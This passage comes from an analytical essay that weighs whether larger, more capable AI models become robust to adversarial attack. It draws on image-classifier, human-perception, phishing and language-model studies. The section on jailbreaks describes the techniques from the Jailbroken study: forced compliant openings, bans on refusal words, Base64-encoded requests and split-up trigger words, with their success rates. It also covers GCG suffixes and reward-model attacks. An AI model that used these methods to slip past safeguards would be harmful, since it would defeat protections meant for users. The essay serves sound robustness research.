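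The evidence from real classifiers of that period is suggestive. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. This is what one would expect if more data lets a model make better use of weak features. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be fooled by smaller changes. This fits badly with the experiments that Bubeck and Sellke cite, in which larger networks were more robust, although classifiers differ in many ways besides size and accuracy.

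*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes the same point in different terms, arguing that accuracy on a fixed dataset rewards sensitivity to every predictive correlation, including those that break when conditions change. It recommends models that separate causes from mere correlations, and cites a proof that any agent robust across many environments must have learned a causal model of the world. The proof shows that robustness requires understanding, but the deficit view needs the converse, that understanding produces robustness. The proof also concerns changes in the environment rather than attackers.

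### A network with no errors in twenty million tests

In the toy model, a typical classifier makes visible mistakes even without an attacker. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a case where testers could find none. The network had to tell which of two spheres a point in 500 dimensions lay on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so measuring the point's distance from the centre is enough to solve the task.

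"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The network made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, still found errors. They were on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

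The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains this. Any point on the sphere can be treated as its north pole. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above or below the equator is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A network's errors are farthest from other points when they all lie in a cap around the pole. But a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of 0.10, so most points are only about 0.10 away from it. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the errors can do better than roughly this.

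The theorem partly supports the deficit view, because on this task it ties robustness to ordinary accuracy, and a network with no errors at all would be safe. But robustness improves much more slowly than accuracy. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million, a factor of 100,000, raises the limit only from about 0.10 to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler network whose boundary between the two answers is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), so they could check the length of each of its 500 axes. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on another 20 million, although more than 300 of the axes had the wrong length. Some were too long and others too short, so the errors cancelled out on a typical point. An attacker can make the network misclassify a point by moving it along the incorrect axes.

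They then started the same network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose sharply, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The training data and the network were adequate, but training moved the network away from the perfect solution because the loss also falls when the network becomes more confident on typical points. Of all these results, this one shows most directly that ordinary training can lower the average loss without protecting against the worst case.

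In another run, however, the ellipsoid network trained on a steady supply of new points instead of a fixed million, and it reached a perfect solution with no adversarial errors. More data therefore fixed the problem for a network whose design suited the task, but not for the more standard network, which was also trained on 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) later described a different method that solves the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of data, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

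It is doubtful how far this applies to photographs. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of pictures and lay an average distance of 6.59 from a picture. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, that distance was only 1.3, so geometry did not prevent a network from being much more robust at the same accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the spheres as a warning but says that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

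Supporters of the deficit view could say that the spheres prove their point because the network never understood the rule. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point is at one of two distances. This seems right, but it means that a perfect score on 20 million ordinary tests did not show whether the network understood the task. If robustness comes from understanding, then capability as researchers measure it is a poor guide to when robustness will arrive.

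The same forum post describes a 2018 disagreement between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles" in what a model learns, which a powerful enough search would find and more computing power would not remove. Christiano was more optimistic, but he was counting on work aimed at robustness. He guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network than classifying most of them, and that *adversarial training* would probably work with enough capacity and data.

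### Following the wrong instruction

A chatbot can be fooled in two ways. It may misread its situation, for example by taking a scam email for a message from its user. Or it may read the situation correctly and still act on the wrong instruction, as a clerk might hand over a file while knowing that the caller has no right to it. The deficit view easily accounts for misreading, since better models read better. It is less clear that better reading helps when the model has already understood the request.

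*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how companies train chatbots. The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long superseded, on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. They labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer.

Researchers call one weakness competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these objectives against each other. One attack tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase such as "Absolutely! Here's". The instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for ignoring such instructions. After that opening, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation, so the model tends to answer.

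This attack worked on 22% of the requests with GPT-4, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!" and 3% with no attack. It never worked on Claude v1.3. Another attack, which forbade apologies and words such as "cannot", worked on 25% of requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude, but on none when the researchers reversed the rules. The samples are small (22% is seven of 32 requests). Still, every prompt contained the harmful request in plain English, and GPT-4 refused 94% of the requests when they came alone. The difference is therefore hard to explain as a failure to recognize what the user was asking for.

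The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from an enormous range of text and then gets its safety training on a much narrower range, so it has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. One example is the ability to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. When harmful requests were written in Base64 and the prompt asked for a reply in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. Both models had evidently learned to read Base64, since their answers were on topic, but they had probably seen few or no Base64 requests in their safety training.

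Combining several such tricks raised the success rate to 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. At least one of the attacks worked on every request.

Wei and colleagues argue that scale will not remove either weakness. In their example training method, safety training also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original and rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well, so refusing has to compete with other aims at every size. Larger models also gain abilities that their safety training doesn't automatically cover. Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this explanation because they could not look inside the models.

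Later researchers have mostly refined the account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons safeguards fail are still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide further support for mismatched generalisation.

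A good reply is that judging whose instruction counts is itself a capability. People have to learn that a stranger's email carries no authority, and that a rule about how to begin a letter is no reason to help with a crime, and some learn this better than others. A model that understood everything else about its situation but could not rank its instructions would have a gap in its understanding, and on the deficit view, scale should fill that gap. Wei and colleagues come close to part of this argument when they call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that can't read Base64 will miss a request written in it.

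But they present parity as something developers have to bring about, and one of their attacks shows why it may not come by itself. They asked GPT-4 to list the words that made a request objectionable, and it chose sensibly. They then broke up those words in the original request, and GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests in that form. GPT-4 could recognize the problem, but the attackers used that ability more effectively than the model's safeguards did.

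A model could judge perfectly which instruction it ought to follow and still follow a different one. Predicting text well may require a model to work out who has authority over whom, but it does not require the model to obey the right person, because the text it learns from includes plenty of people who obey the wrong one. One could test whether judgement is the problem by asking a model which instruction in a prompt it ought to follow, and then giving it the same prompt to act on. If the model answers wrongly whenever the attack works, the deficit view is right about the cause, but if it names the right instruction and then follows the other one, better judgement will not fix the problem.

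## Whether humans are robust in the way the argument assumes

People are the deficit view's example of a system that understands what it sees and therefore resists attack. They seem to ignore the tiny perturbations that make a classifier give wrong answers. But attackers find those perturbations by calculating how a particular network responds to a change in each pixel, and nobody can make that calculation for a brain. Researchers have had to attack people indirectly, by showing them pictures altered to fool networks.

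### Altered pictures

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten image classifiers to imitate how the eye blurs things away from the centre of vision. They searched for small changes to pictures that made the classifiers mistake a cat for a dog, or a dog for a cat. The changes were visible, but none moved a colour value by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and pressed a button for "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

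Any change that degrades a picture will cause some mistakes, so the experiment also included pictures with the attack's change flipped upside down, which hardly affected networks. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on pictures with the flipped change. In some trials neither available answer was right, such as when a picture of an aeroplane had been altered towards "dog". People then chose the animal the attack was aimed at more often than chance, so the changes steered their answers as well as making the pictures harder to recognise.

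The effect on people was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of people, in which the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. The attacks of Elsayed and colleagues succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that had not been used to make the pictures, but they generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

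Veerabadran and colleagues then dropped the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, they asked 389 people which of two versions of a photograph, of an omelette for example, looked more like a cat. One version had been changed to push networks towards "cat" and the other to push them towards something else. In an account for a general audience, Google DeepMind (2024) notes that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Yet when no colour value had moved by more than 2, they picked the "cat" version 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time, so the attack shifted the network's choices roughly eighteen times as far from chance as people's.

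People also couldn't answer the question by recognising the object, as they normally would, because both pictures plainly showed an omelette and they had to decide which was more like a cat. When they had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of up to 16. Human vision evidently picks up some of the pattern that networks use, as one might expect if Ilyas and colleagues are right that the pattern is real, but the pattern rarely determines what a person sees.

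Some of the earlier evidence for shared perception is weaker. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how machines will label images designed to fool them, including collages and television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, attributing much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and finding that agreement drops to near chance under tighter controls. The dispute mostly concerns images that look obviously odd, so it doesn't cast doubt on the small shifts that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

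All of these pictures came from classifiers unlike human vision in many ways. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks, and the effect on people was far larger. People saw an altered picture of an animal for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. The changes had a total size of at most 30, on a scale where two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of that size does not affect people's answers, but after these changes about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were designed to make people choose a particular category, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect.

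Elsayed and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why their pictures did not fool people with unlimited time. Feedback connections in the brain might make people fundamentally more robust, or people might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that ordinary networks are too different from brains to reveal. The results of Gaziv and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least for brief viewing, because they used a better model of human vision and found a weakness that ordinary networks had not revealed. Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because even their best network is an imperfect model of human vision.

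People still needed about twice as much change as the adversarially trained networks did to be equally confused. The changes were also not tiny. A total change of 30, spread evenly over a picture, would move each colour value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used.

It's also unclear whether people were making mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as changed when it differs from the category of the starting picture. They found much the same effect for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. If people who studied one of these pictures for a minute also saw a bird instead of the original dog, it would be reasonable to say the picture now showed a bird. An attack has to leave the correct answer unchanged, and these alterations may have changed it. Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that people's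 answers are stable everywhere within that distance of an ordinary photograph.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses brain scans of people looking at photographs to build network models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. As in the work of Gaziv and colleagues, networks with adversarial training behaved more like the brain than standard ones did. The perturbations were too small for people to notice, and it is still unknown how real brain activity responds to them.

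These experiments give little reason to credit understanding for the resistance people do have. Some of it comes from the eye. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a perturbation in fine detail away from the centre of vision never reaches the brain, so it can't mislead anyone. Veerabadran and colleagues list four likely reasons for the remaining difference between people and models: richer visual experience, the many purposes that vision serves, a sense of three-dimensional objects and the brain's feedback connections. A defender of the deficit view could count the richer experience and the sense of objects as parts of understanding, but feedback connections are a feature of the brain's design.

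### What an attacker can do to a model but not to a person

Suppose a person and a model each fail on one in 100,000 of the inputs an attacker might try. An attacker who can try a million inputs on a copy of the model will find about ten that work, and can then use them on the original. A person might put up with twenty attempts before walking away, which gives the attacker a one in 5,000 chance of finding an input that works. The person would seem far more robust, even though both fail at the same rate.

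| | A person | A model behind a company's interface | A model with downloadable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Few | Many, until the company steps in | Unlimited |
| Starting afresh after a failed attempt | No | Usually, in a new conversation | Always |
| Calculating the effect of each small change | No | Rarely | Yes |

The attack on KataGo came from a program that played against a fixed copy of it many times, and an amateur later learned to win in the same way. In an online discussion of the attack, one participant imagined giving an attacker the same access to a Go professional. A program would play the professional, travel back in time to the same moment and play again, millions of times, while a strong amateur studied the games. The participant thought the program might find a type of position that the professional always misjudges, but wasn't sure.

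Another participant found it plausible that some bizarre sequence of moves would beat a professional Go player, perhaps by causing something like a seizure. But the participant would be surprised if another human could easily learn a trick that beats a professional, the way an amateur learned the trick that beats KataGo.

The usual reply is that finding a trick can be much harder than using it. A program found the weakness in KataGo, and the amateur only had to study what the program did. Chess players likewise memorise moves that are not the best available but lead a particular opponent into trouble. This answers the point about learnability, but not the related point that few human players beyond the beginner stage would fall for the trick that beats KataGo. Replaying games against a professional might well reveal blind spots, but none so basic.

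Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers have tried it with a model of a person instead. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a simple game in which people repeatedly choose between two squares and see a smiley face whenever their choice earns a reward. A program designed to make people prefer one square decided before each choice which squares would earn a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game.

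Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network to imitate the choices of 484 people, then trained the attacking program against that network, because they judged that people would play too slowly for the number of games the program needed. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose the square it was steering them toward 70% of the time. It did this mainly by putting rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players didn't see most of those rewards.

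The attack was somewhat stronger against the imitation, which chose the preferred square 76.4% of the time. A program trained against a different kind of simulated learner got the same imitation to choose that square only 58.1% of the time. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on how closely the attacker's copy resembles the target, and anyone who downloads a model's parameters has an exact copy.

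The players sensibly favoured the square that had been rewarding them, though, and better understanding could not have revealed the rewards they never saw. A Go professional can see the whole board, so an attacker cannot hide anything there. The result is better evidence that an attacker can succeed by practising on a copy of its target than that human judgement has flaws like KataGo's.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) reports a similar result for teams of people working with an AI assistant that began working against them after ten honest rounds. An attacker trained on a data-driven model of the team's behaviour significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams. An attacker based on a psychological theory of trust had a smaller effect on 12 other teams, and that effect could have been due to chance.

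### Deceiving competent adults

Con artists can deceive people without having a copy of their victim to practice on. Phishing emails, for example, are meant to get the recipient to click on a harmful link or give away a password. They are a useful comparison with prompt injection because both arrive among ordinary messages and contain a request that the recipient shouldn't follow.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health. Each of its 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff, received one test email a month. In the first month, 9.7% clicked on the link. By the end, 56% had done so at least once, and one person had fallen for every email.

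These employees had to complete security training every year and knew that their employer sometimes sent test phishing emails. How recently they had completed the training made no significant difference to whether they clicked. Which email they received mattered much more. Only 1.8% clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about changes to the vacation policy.

This attacker was weak by the standards of attacks on models. It had eight attempts per person, did not tailor the emails to individuals and did not revise them after a failure. More careful attacks succeed more often. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that 12% of recipients clicked when sent arbitrary phishing emails, compared with 54% when sent emails by human experts. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote did as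 well as the experts' emails. These percentages are rough because the study had only 101 recipients across four groups.

A click is a mild failure, because an employee may still notice something wrong before typing in a password. Many of the people who click could presumably have explained what was suspicious about the email if asked to inspect it. A supporter of the deficit view might say that they misunderstood the email at that moment, which is true in a sense, but they had the knowledge and didn't apply it to every email on a busy day. If a model has to be more reliable than that, making it understand phishing as well as a hospital employee does will not be enough.

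Stage magic shows the difference between understanding and perception even more clearly. The audience knows that the magician is about to deceive them, but most of them still can't see where the coin went. Their understanding does protect them from drawing the wrong conclusion, since hardly anybody leaves the theatre believing that the coin ceased to exist. They can withhold judgement because nobody asks them to act on what they saw. By contrast, an office worker with two hundred emails or a model with a web page to summarise has to act on nearly everything in them.

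Magicians can also use lighting, gestures and the angle of view, while an attacker playing Go can only choose moves. A target's skill at the task helps less when the attacker controls more of what the target sees.

### Learning from one defeat

A person who loses to a strange strategy at Go remembers it, and other players hear about it. A model with fixed parameters will lose to the same strategy every time until somebody retrains it. Every copy of the model also has the same flaw, whereas different people are fooled by different things. This difference between people and models holds up better than any other, because it doesn't depend on how much access the attacker has and would remain even if people were just as easy to fool the first time.

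People may learn little from being fooled once. In the phishing experiment, most employees who clicked on a link immediately saw a notice that they had fallen for a test, with advice on how to spot the next one. A control group saw only an error message. Over the whole experiment, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

That figure probably understates what people learned from being caught, because the average includes many people who had not yet clicked on anything and so had seen no training. More than half of the visits to the training page lasted under ten seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

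The emails also changed from month to month, so the experiment tested whether people recognise a new trick of the same kind, and many did not. It provides little evidence about whether they fall for the *same* trick twice. Participants in the discussion of KataGo noted that retrained models have a similar problem, because after a program has learned to beat one attack, a search can find another. People keep a real advantage on exact repeats, but a much smaller one against an attacker who varies the approach. Some victims of manipulation do not learn even from repeats, and return many times to a person who has deceived them.

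Scale alone would not give a model this kind of learning. A model ten times larger still has fixed parameters while people are using it, and like a small model, it keeps nothing from a failed conversation. To learn from defeat, a model needs a way to store what happened and use it the next time, which developers have to build.

Scale could make that mechanism work better. A model has to detect that it was fooled, often without being told, and then generalize broadly enough to resist variations of the attack but not so broadly that it refuses harmless requests. A more capable model should be better at both. There is also some evidence that larger models learn more from the same amount of training data, so a defender of the deficit view could reasonably expect them to become robust after fewer successful attacks.

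Even a good memory protects a model only against attackers who have to practise on the version that keeps the memory. An attacker with the parameters can rehearse on a copy, wipe its memory after each attempt and approach the real system only once the attack works. A company that keeps its model's parameters private is in a stronger position, because it can watch for failures across all its users and use what it learns from one conversation to protect the others. That would be faster than word of mouth among Go players, but it would be deliberate work on robustness rather than a by-product of scale.

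Step 3 therefore supports less than the argument needs. People recognise objects well and are far less sensitive to small perturbations than standard classifiers, so good vision does not require that degree of fragility. It does not follow that understanding protects them, and weak attackers deceive competent adults often enough that a model that matched human understanding could still be deceived. If a model also faces unlimited attempts and cannot remember the previous one, it would need to be considerably more robust than a person to do as well.

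## What larger models did in controlled experiments

The most direct way to test whether larger models are more robust is to train a series of models that differ in little but size, then attack them all in the same way. Comparing successive generations of commercial chatbots can't isolate the effect of size, because each generation also has different data, different safety training and often extra filters. Researchers have run the controlled experiment on image classifiers and language models, though these models are much smaller than today's leading systems.

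### Image classifiers

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that larger ImageNet networks could be more robust, especially if they also had adversarial training. Adversarial training worked against attacks that alter a picture in a single step, but did little against attacks that refine the alteration over several steps.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (2019), Xie and Yuille then tried much deeper networks. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points in networks with adversarial training, but raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.5 points in networks with ordinary training. The benefit continued up to 638 layers, and Xie and Yuille concluded that so-called deep networks were still shallow for adversarial training. This fits Paul Christiano's 2018 guess, but both the guess and the result are about size combined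 with adversarial training.

By 2023, about six years of work had raised the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 71%, and the best models were often very large ones from industrial laboratories. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much longer computing power could drive this progress. They adversarially trained 320 networks with between 36 and 266 million parameters. They also varied the length of training, the strength of the training attacks and whether the training set included a million computer-generated pictures. They tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and fitted a curve to the best networks at each level of training compute:

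accuracy under attack = constant × (training compute)^0.01.

An exponent of 0.01 is tiny. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times the compute. (The exponent is rounded, so this is very rough, but even an exponent of 0.015 would require about 75,000 times.)

But other teams had already reached 71% without using millions of times as much compute. The curve therefore describes the training recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, and better recipes can easily beat it. When they copied a published recipe that had reportedly reached 63.58%, they got only 59.92%, even after carefully checking their code and settings. On their curve, closing that gap by scale alone would take nearly 400 times as much compute, so some unidentified detail of the training mattered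 more than any increase in scale they could have managed.

The data may have been one bottleneck. A million generated pictures turns out to be few for this purpose. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used up to 100 million when they measured how robustness scales, and 500 million for their best network. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on sets of different sizes and fitted the formula

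loss under attack = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. (B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are, and the loss mixes some ordinary error with the error under attack.) Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding pictures shrinks the second, but neither affects E, which is what remains when both are unlimited.

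With high-quality training images, the best use of extra compute was to increase the number of parameters and the amount of training data at about the same rate. A network with 79 million parameters and more training images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, beating the 70.69% of the previous record-holder, which had 267 million parameters and the same training cost. The older network lost despite its higher ratio of parameters to data, the quantity that matters in the law of robustness. Even among adversarially trained networks, a larger network is not always more robust.

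Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 93.68% of the test pictures correctly with no attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack also lower its accuracy under attack, so that accuracy isn't directly comparable with the attack success rates used for language models. A closer equivalent is the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong, which is (93.68 − 73.71) ÷ 93.68, or about 21%.

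According to the fitted formula, accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That is up to a billion times as many operations as their best network used, which was a little over 10^21. They conclude that the problem needs more efficient training methods and better network designs, rather than scale alone.

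### When the attack changes the picture

A plateau at 90% could result from how the benchmark scores answers, rather than from a limit on how robust scale can make a network. The benchmark keeps each picture's original label and marks a network wrong whenever its answer differs from that label. This is fair as long as the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged.

Suppose an attack alters a hundred pictures of horses, and ten of them now really look like dogs. A perfect observer would call those ten "dog" and score 90%, because the benchmark still labels them "horse". To score 95%, a network would have to answer "horse" for some pictures that no longer show one. In that case the plateau would be a property of the test, and the test could not measure any robustness beyond it.

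To find out whether this was happening, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under attack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The people got an average of about 64% of the attacked pictures right. If they got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their overall score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 got 44% right, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

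People did about 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions, so the attack caused most of the difficulty, though some pictures were already hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. The team classed a picture as still valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Some of these no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable animal of the wrong kind.

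Changes meant to fool an adversarially trained network can also change what people see in a picture. An ordinary network can be fooled by patterns that people don't notice, so an attacker doesn't need to change anything else. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many of those patterns, so the changes that still work are more likely to alter what the picture shows. Gaziv and colleagues also used adversarially trained networks to change what people saw in photographs.

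The trial was small, and its three labellers were members of the team that ran it. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than the labellers. It does show that a person can no longer find the labelled object in many of the attacked pictures. The match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates a curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, and such a close match could be partly luck.

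Invalid pictures, whose original label no longer fits, also explain only some of the network's errors. Removing them raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy for people to 96.46%. The network still trails people by about 17 percentage points, even though it was trained specifically for robustness on one of the easiest datasets in the field.

The problem persists in later work. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, its robust models score between 26% and 64% under AutoAttack, with changes to each colour value limited to 4. Its selection leaves out the best results on record, since its robust CIFAR-10 models reach at most 64%, below the network from 2024. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8, every robust model was less accurate on clean pictures than an ordinary model of the same design, and the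 directly matched ones fell short by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The title of another 2026 paper, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also suggests that the problem is unsolved.

### Language models without safety training

None of these image experiments tests whether scale works by itself, because the networks that showed the gains all had adversarial training. Howe and colleagues tested this more directly on language models. They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models with the same design, trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. The researchers replaced each model's last layer so that it could sort texts into two classes, which left the models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained every model on 20,000 ordinary examples of each task, without any safety training, and attacked it by adding ten tokens chosen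 by GCG to the end of each text.

The effect of size depended on the task:

| Task | Smallest model, no attack | Largest model, no attack | Attack success rate as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to below 20% |
| Is an email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |

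Nobody had trained these models to resist attacks, but on the film-review task the largest resisted most of them. If the experiment had used only this task, it would have looked like strong support for the deficit view.

On the spam task, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. All the models were nearly perfect at recognising spam when there was no attacker, so nobody could have predicted this from their ordinary accuracy. On the word-length task, the larger models were clearly more accurate on ordinary examples but no harder to fool, so a model can get better at a task without getting more robust at it.

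A person who can recognise spam would have no trouble with ten stray tokens added to an email, so it's hard to excuse a model's errors on the grounds that it had never seen such a thing. The prompt for the word-length task even included an instruction to ignore everything after the second word. Comparing the lengths of "initial" and "smooch" takes little understanding, and it's hard to argue that a model of 12 billion parameters was too small to grasp the question.

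Results were even less clear for Qwen2.5, a newer model family with much better benchmark scores. Howe and colleagues tested sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Size seemed to help with film reviews and with judging which of two chatbot replies was more harmless. It didn't help with spam, and it had no obvious effect on judging which reply was more helpful. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also reduced the differences, since larger models generated much of it. Attacks other than GCG gave similarly mixed results.

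All these comparisons count only examples that a model got right before the attack. Without that rule, weak models would look less robust than they are, especially on requests that a chatbot should refuse. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 chatbot refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests in the test, while the largest refused 98.1%. If an attack broke exactly a third of each model's refusals, the small model would answer 63% of all the requests and the large one 35%. The large model would seem far more robust even though the attack worked equally well on both.

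This rule tests each model on a slightly different set of examples. A larger model gets more of them right, and the extra ones are presumably harder, so an attacker may find them easier to flip. That could make large models look a little worse than they are. But it can't explain the result on spam, where the smallest and largest models differ in accuracy by one percentage point before the attack, so the extra examples could hardly add more than a point to the attack success rate.

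### Reward models

A more recent comparison, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), avoids this drawback. It studied reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers when training it. Each test prompt came with one good answer and three bad ones. The researchers kept only prompts for which every model tested ranked the good answer first before any attack, then attacked all the models on the same hundred prompts.

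The researchers compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs (a preferred answer and a rejected one). As far as they knew, the models had no adversarial training. In an injection attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted the attack as successful if the answer's score went up. In the other attacks, they edited a bad answer step by step, up to 512 times, until it outscored the good one.

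| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |
| Simple typing and word-order changes | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Token swaps chosen using the model's internals | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by another model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

The largest model was about four times as likely as the smallest to give a higher score to an answer with an irrelevant sentence in it. The mid-sized model did best against the editing attacks every time, and the largest was about as weak as the smallest. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness does not necessarily increase with model size or task performance.

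The injection figures are easy to overinterpret. All three are low, and any rise in the score counts as a success, however slight. Three models are too few to distinguish a trend from chance, and the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the 8-billion-parameter model started from an earlier release of Llama (Meta's family of open models) than the other two. Still, the table rules out the idea that an eightfold increase in size reliably helps. The largest model tied with the smallest on three attacks and did worse on the fourth, which should not have happened if robustness simply followed from capability.

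*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) similarly observes that when a model uses more compute while answering, better results on ordinary inputs do not necessarily bring better results on adversarial ones.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

Size made a more consistent difference once Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new adversarial examples and added these to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some clean. They strengthened the attacks each round because a model that has learned to resist a weak attack learns little more from it.

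On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. On the spam task, adversarial training reduced the success rate of an attack of a given strength on Pythia models from about 50% to less than 10%, using only 0.001% of the compute originally used to train the models.

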